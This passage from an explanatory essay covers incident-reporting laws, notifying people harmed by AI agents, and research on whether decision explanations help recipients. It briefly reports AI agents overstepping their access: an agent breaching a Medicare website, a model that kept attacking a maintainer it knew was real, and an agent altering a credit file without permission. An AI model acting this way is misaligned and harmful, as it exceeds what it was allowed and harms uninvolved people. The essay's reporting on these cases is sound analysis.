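She can't investigate this herself, because that requires access to the model and its full written reasoning. Only a few people at AISI and Anthropic saw the unredacted transcripts. AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so both had a stake in the findings. They arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the incident too, which is probably the closest an outsider can get to checking it.

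### Which reports reach the person harmed

Most incident-reporting laws require a company to inform an authority. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, while Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. Data-breach laws are older and cover breaches from any cause, including those caused by an agent.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must anyone tell the person harmed? |
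|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model that then causes death or injury | The developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The developer to New York State | 72 hours | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider to the national market surveillance authority | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents | No |
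| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | No |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | The controller to the people whose data it held | Without undue delay | Yes |

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach, which killed or injured nobody and was far from catastrophic in scale. The law also covers deception by a model, but only when the model deceives its own developer to escape control, so deceiving a volunteer programmer falls outside that provision. Even when a report is due, California exempts it from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, so an outsider is unlikely to learn of her own case that way.

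Like Article 86, Article 73 probably has no practical effect before December 2027, but it contains two useful ideas. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, but to the EU's AI Office.

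Only the notice under Article 34 has to go to the person herself. It must describe the breach in plain language and give the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact. It doesn't have to explain why an agent caused the breach. Unauthorised alteration counts as a breach, so the credit agency should notify the stranger whose loan appeared as unpaid if the risk to her is high. Her lost mortgage suggests that it is. The duty falls on the agency because it held the data. But if the change looks like a routine update, only the landlord's records may show that his agent made it by mistake, and the GDPR doesn't clearly oblige him to tell the agency.

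A breach notice also depends on the kind of data the agent accessed. Under a rule like Article 34, Medicare patients would not be notified if OpenAI's finding about their records holds. The software maintainer would not be notified either, because the agent did not harm him by exposing his data.

Australia may go further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. No such duty exists yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations are for officials to consider time-bound reporting, with no rule or start date set. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

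In the Medicare case, notifying the government would also have notified the victim, because a government agency owned the website. But if an agent enters the system of a dentist or a small charity, a report to the government will help the owner only if an official passes it on. The reasons for keeping an incident out of the news until the owner has fixed the weakness don't apply to telling the owner privately.

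### What an outsider needs to know

The rental applicant needed to know what in her file would have changed the result. For an outsider who never applied for anything, that kind of explanation easily turns into advice about her own conduct. Kwon, for instance, suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, which may be sensible but doesn't explain why OpenAI's agent was trying to get in. It matters more whether a change by the organisation that ran the agent, such as a narrower permission or a clear prohibition, would have stopped it.

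What else belongs in the account follows from what the outsider has to do with it:

- To limit the damage, she needs to know what the agent reached or changed, when, whether it still has access, and who received altered information.
- To judge whether it could happen again, she needs to know the agent's task, what allowed it to reach her, and what the organisation has changed since.
- To get a remedy, she needs the names of the organisations that ran the agent and held her data, a contact at each, and an assurance that they are keeping the evidence.
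- To decide how far to believe all this, she needs to know which statements rest on logs, which on tests and which only on the agent's own words.

The credit agency, with help from the landlord, could write to the stranger like this:

> On 3 March, an AI agent working for a landlord changed your credit file without permission. It marked a loan that you had repaid as unpaid. **You did nothing to cause this.** Your bank received the wrong entry on 9 March, and we corrected it on 20 March. We have told the bank about the error and asked it to reconsider any decision based on that entry. The agent was looking up someone else and needed only to read our records, but we had also given it the ability to change them. We have now removed that ability. **We do not yet know why it changed your file.** The agent's own notes describe your file as a duplicate, but we have not tested whether that was the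 reason. We found no other changes by this agent in our logs, which go back only to 1 January. We are keeping the evidence and will write again by 15 April. You can contact our disputes desk or the landlord, whose details are below, and you can complain to the data protection authority. You may also be entitled to compensation.

The letter treats the agent's note as a lead to investigate. It also gives the limits of the search, so she knows that an error from last year could have gone unnoticed. She doesn't need a technical description of how the agent made the change, though the owner of a system that an agent has broken into does need one, sent through a secure channel, to repair the system.

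The agency could send most of this within days because it doesn't have to understand the agent first. AISI published its account of the events a week after noticing them, but didn't publish its investigation of the reasons until 23 October, almost three months after the discovery. If the agency waited for that kind of investigation before telling the stranger what happened, she would be left without her mortgage and with no idea whom to ask.

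The later letter matters too, because early explanations can turn out to be wrong. A maintainer who was told in August that the model had mistaken him for a simulated character should also be told that, in replays run in October, the model kept attacking even when it could read in its notes that he was real.

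## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Explaining how an AI system works can make people less inclined to challenge its results. In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

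| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The gain in trust is large, though even with an explanation people on average still leaned towards appealing. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, so the explanation seems to have worked largely by showing respect. Respect matters to someone who has just lost a case, but it isn't evidence that the ruling was right. The press release mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, so the drop in appeals could come from people abandoning hopeless cases or good ones.

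### What makes a refusal seem fair

A larger experiment tested which kinds of reasons have this effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusals: an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Each participant saw one style of letter, signed by an official or marked as fully automated, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. These are the gains over a letter that gave no reasons, averaged over the three cases:

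| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Specific reasons raised fairness ratings most for automated decisions. With no reasons or only general ones, people rated human decisions fairer than automated ones by about half a point or more. With specific reasons, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

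Overall, whether the letter gave a cause or a counterfactual made no significant difference. In the daycare case, however, people preferred the cause ("no place is available") to the counterfactual (the mother could have had a place if she had considered centres further away). Perhaps the counterfactual sounded like blame. A landlord who writes "You would have got the flat with a higher income" also risks sounding as if they blame the applicant.

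The participants could not check whether the daycare centres were full. They rated the letter as fairer because it was specific, and a specific but false explanation would presumably have raised their ratings as much. They were also judging letters to other people. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants received a randomly assigned result themselves, and those who "failed" rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who "passed". Being refused may therefore lower perceived fairness by roughly as much as a specific explanation raises it, although the two experiments are too different for an exact comparison.

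Other findings are less uniform. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports one study in which transparency raised perceived fairness and another in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles, whereas a real applicant gets only one letter.

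More encouragingly, people in the review rated a system as less fair when explanations helped them see that it distributed its benefits unevenly, and as fairer when explanations revealed an even distribution. So people sometimes use the information in an explanation. An organisation that judges its letters by satisfaction scores would have a reason to leave out information that reveals an uneven distribution.

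### Explanations that explain nothing

A "placebic" explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information, such as "The allocation of daycare places is based on the applicable regulations." Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people dietary recommendations with a real explanation, a placebic one or none. The results suggest that placebic explanations produce about as much trust as real ones, but the sample was too small to settle the matter.

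Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured understanding as well as satisfaction. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing a state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also received useful explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another received placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Then everyone took a test without help:

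| Group (63 people each) | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 years |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 years |

People given placebic explanations, which contain no useful information, did no better than people given none, yet they were as satisfied with the AI agent as those given useful explanations. The benefit of useful explanations was modest. People who received them clearly did better than those given placebic ones, but their advantage over people given no explanation was statistically significant only for the bonus payments they earned, not for their average error. Participants were learning a task and had not been refused anything.

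The promise of an explanation can have a similar effect. According to *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, just knowing that they can look up how an algorithm works may give consumers a false sense of understanding and lead them to rely on its recommendations without good reason. For example, a link marked "How we decide" could reassure applicants who never click on it.

The landlord's poor letter, with its "careful consideration" and "insufficient income", might therefore do quite well in a survey. To find out whether a letter works, the landlord would have to ask applicants who have read it which facts counted, where those facts came from, and what to do if one is wrong.

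### When fewer appeals are good news

Suppose a landlord's agent refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. The figures below are invented. They compare a letter without reasons, a letter that merely reassures, and one that helps people recognise mistakes:

| Letter | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals | Wrong refusals nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
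| No reasons | 540 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Reassuring | 405 | 45 | 450 | 55 |
| Informative | 180 | 80 | 260 | 20 |

Both letters with reasons reduce the number of appeals. But the reassuring one leaves 15 more people with a wrong refusal than silence would, while the informative one halves the number. A study that reports only the average intention to appeal can't tell them apart. It would have to compare appeals by people whom the system treated rightly with appeals by people whom it treated wrongly:

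Benefit = share of wrongly refused who appeal − share of rightly refused who appeal

The benefit is zero for the first two letters and 60 percentage points for the informative one.

None of the recipient experiments above reports this comparison. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) comes closest. In a field experiment at a technology firm and several online experiments, it compared explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of its purpose. Participants considered the statement of purpose fair even when an algorithm with a fair goal used an unfair mechanism. A statement such as "We use an AI agent so that every applicant gets equal treatment" could therefore make a refusal seem fair whatever the agent did.

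In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues varied whether the system was right, but their 218 participants were making decisions rather than being affected by them. Each participant read six job applicants' CVs alongside an algorithm's score for each. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants partly corrected the wrong scores, but those who also saw an explanation corrected them less. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

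This result matters most for the person who reviews the applicant's objection. If the landlord's lettings manager reads the agent's account first, it may make a wrong refusal look sounder, so he should probably form his own view of the file before reading it. The result may not apply to the applicant, because she knows something about her payments that isn't in the file.

Researchers could directly test whether explanations help the people who receive them. They could give volunteers decisions based on the volunteers' own records, plant a mistake in some of those records, and vary the letter explaining the decision. They would mainly measure how many people find the mistake and challenge the decision, and how many challenge a correct decision.

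### How people use their rights

It is hard to find good figures on how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, or how many successfully challenge a decision. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in UK courts and legal services, found none that examined the effects on people whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. The evaluations mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools did their tasks.

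The evidence about credit files is better. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about 1,000 people went through their credit reports with a researcher's help. Roughly a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. The figures are old and concern files, not decisions. They suggest that ordinary people can find and correct mistakes when they have the record and someone to help, but they don't show how many would do so alone after a refusal.

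Court cases are a poor substitute for such figures because few complaints reach a court. *Beyond Explanation* warns that someone who never learns why a decision went against them may never sue. It lists the lack of a reason as one of five barriers to a challenge. People also need evidence, somewhere to take the dispute, clear standards for judging it and a remedy that works. For example, a platform might tell a user exactly when it removed a post but offer no way to appeal.

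### The dispute over individual explanations

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". Because institutions decide who gets jobs, loans and homes, people need to know enough about the rules to pursue their own aims within them, and enough about how an institution applied those rules to object to mistakes. The applicant could use the landlord's formula to look for a flat she can get, and his list of missed payments to contest the refusal.

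Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on how many people complain or on whether explanations make them feel better. It establishes that people need explanations in order to speak for themselves, but not that explanations are enough, so it is weaker as a guide to what institutions should do first. Knowing the rule helps the applicant little if she can't afford any flat in the city, and knowing about the namesake's payment helps her little if nobody has to listen to her.

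The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that individual rights leave the work to people who often lack the time, money or expertise to do it. In the rental case, the applicant has to question the landlord, get her file from the credit agency, prove that she never had an account with the phone company, and make sure the correction reaches the tenant-screening system, all while looking for somewhere to live. Someone who has two jobs or speaks the language poorly may give up. Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in duties on organisations, such as a duty to assess a system's impact before using it.

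Much of this burden comes from how organisations provide explanations, so they can reduce it. If the reasons arrive with the refusal and end with "Are both of these yours?", the applicant can answer in one line. An advice centre or a tenants' association can also read the letter for her. But some of the burden stays with her, because only she knows which phone company she uses. If she is never asked, the mistake will remain.

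Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company formally complies with the law but the consumer gets nothing she can use. In research he cites, lawyers received texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most to a classification. They were unsure how to interpret the highlights because they were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments. Górski expects consumers to do no better with weights and formulas, so he wants companies to give them a justification instead.

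The charge fits a bank that sends a customer a chart of feature weights, but not one that sends a plain letter naming two missed payments and the source of that record. Such a letter is a faithful explanation and also provides much of the justification Górski asks for. A justification can also be made up. Górski suggests that a language model could write one from the case data, but he acknowledges that such models can invent facts and proposes adding logical rules as a safeguard. Someone would still have to check the result against what produced the decision.

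Part of the difficulty is that law and computer science have different requirements for explanations. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several fields of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf. It found that each field needed explanations with different properties, and that existing methods did not fully meet any field's needs. The main shortcomings were in the correctness of explanations and how confident anyone can be in them. According to *The Hollow Explanation*, a blog post by SmarterArticles (2026), a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the literature meant to connect the two disciplines mostly fails to do so.

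*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks technical methods by how well they might satisfy the AI Act, using broader requirements into which a legal expert sorted the properties of explanations. This could help a company choose a method. But the paper also notes that the law doesn't always require an explanation to suit the individual and may let a company write for an "average" customer, so a highly ranked method could still produce a letter that a particular applicant can't use.

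Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret. He argues that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a complex model, so they are too unreliable a basis for overturning an unfair decision. This is a strong argument against relying on Shapley values or LIME, but it is less convincing against rerunning the agent with changed inputs. If the agent accepts the applicant in 16 of 20 runs with one fewer missed payment, those results come from the agent itself, not from an approximation of it.

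Douglas also opposes automated predictions of what people will do, such as whether a borrower will default, because they treat a person's future as settled. An explanation can't resolve this objection, since the applicant might understand her 50 points and still believe that a landlord shouldn't use a score to judge whether she will pay her rent.

### What audits and other remedies can find

An audit compares many decisions to find patterns that can't be seen in a single case. Suppose another applicant has just arrived from abroad. She earns €2,400 a month, wants the same €1,000 flat and has never missed a payment. The credit agency has only a few months of records on her, so it gives her a credit score of 25. She gets 58 points (48 + 10), and the landlord's agent refuses her.

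Her letter can be entirely accurate. The income is right, the score is the one the agency sent, and there is no false entry for her to dispute. She may suspect that the rule is hard on newcomers, but her own file can't show whether it refuses reliable newcomers more often than other reliable tenants. An auditor could find out by calculating a false refusal rate for each group:

False refusal rate = reliable applicants refused ÷ all reliable applicants

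| | Long-settled | Recently arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 20 | 50 |
| False refusal rate | 20% | 50% |

In this invented example, the rule wrongly refuses 5 of the 10 newcomers and 2 of the 10 other applicants. The landlord could then give the credit score less weight or accept rent receipts from abroad. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so a landlord with a few flats would have to pool his records with other landlords to check.

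The calculation also needs information that landlords don't normally have. A refused applicant never moves in, so the landlord doesn't see whether she would have paid. An error rate based on his own records would therefore leave out the good tenants he turned away, which is the mistake that matters to applicants. An auditor could ask refused applicants' later landlords, or the landlord could accept a few people below the pass mark at random and see how they do. Comparing refusal rates is easier, but it doesn't show whether the groups differ in reliability.

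The same audit could easily miss the namesake's payment. If the auditor judges reliability from the credit agency's files, the applicant appears as someone who missed two payments, and her refusal counts as correct. Each remedy therefore catches different errors:

| Remedy | The namesake's payment | The bias against newcomers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter with reasons | Yes, if it lists the entries and she reads it | No, because every fact in each letter is true | The applicant's time |
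| An audit across groups | Not if it relies on the agency's files | Yes, with enough cases | Data on who belongs to which group |
| Published error rates | Only as part of a total, if someone checks the files | Only if the rates are broken down by group | Evidence about people who were refused |
| A collective complaint | Once several people have found such entries | If someone gathers enough cases to compare | An organisation, and people who suspect a problem |
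| Automatic review of refusals | If the reviewer asks her or checks the date of birth | Unlikely, one case at a time | Staff time for every refusal |

Audits can cover the explanations too. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a model may write shorter, more negative or less specific explanations for minority groups. A recipient sees only her own explanation, so she can't notice such a pattern. An auditor who compares explanations across groups can measure it without access to the model.

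Published error rates would help people decide how far to trust a refusal before they know anything about their own case. If the credit agency reported that 1 in 50 of the entries it matched by name alone belonged to someone else, the applicant would have a reason to ask how it had matched hers, although she couldn't know from the rate whether her own entry was wrong.

Collective complaints spread the work that Edwards and Veale worry about, because one organisation can collect letters, pay an expert and deal with the regulator for everyone. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to an investigation of Uber that could establish how the whole system worked, which a single driver could hardly have done. But people join a complaint only if they suspect that a system has wronged them, and applicants who were all given the reason "insufficient income" would have little to compare.

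Automatic review doesn't depend on complaints, so it also reaches people who would never write back. But the reviewer usually has the same file as the agent, so he will probably uphold a mistake like the namesake's payment unless he first asks each applicant to confirm her entries.

The replies can then guide an audit. One applicant who disputes entry B has found a mistake in her own file. If 30 applicants dispute entries that the agency matched by name alone, the agency has reason to check all entries matched that way, including those of people who never replied.
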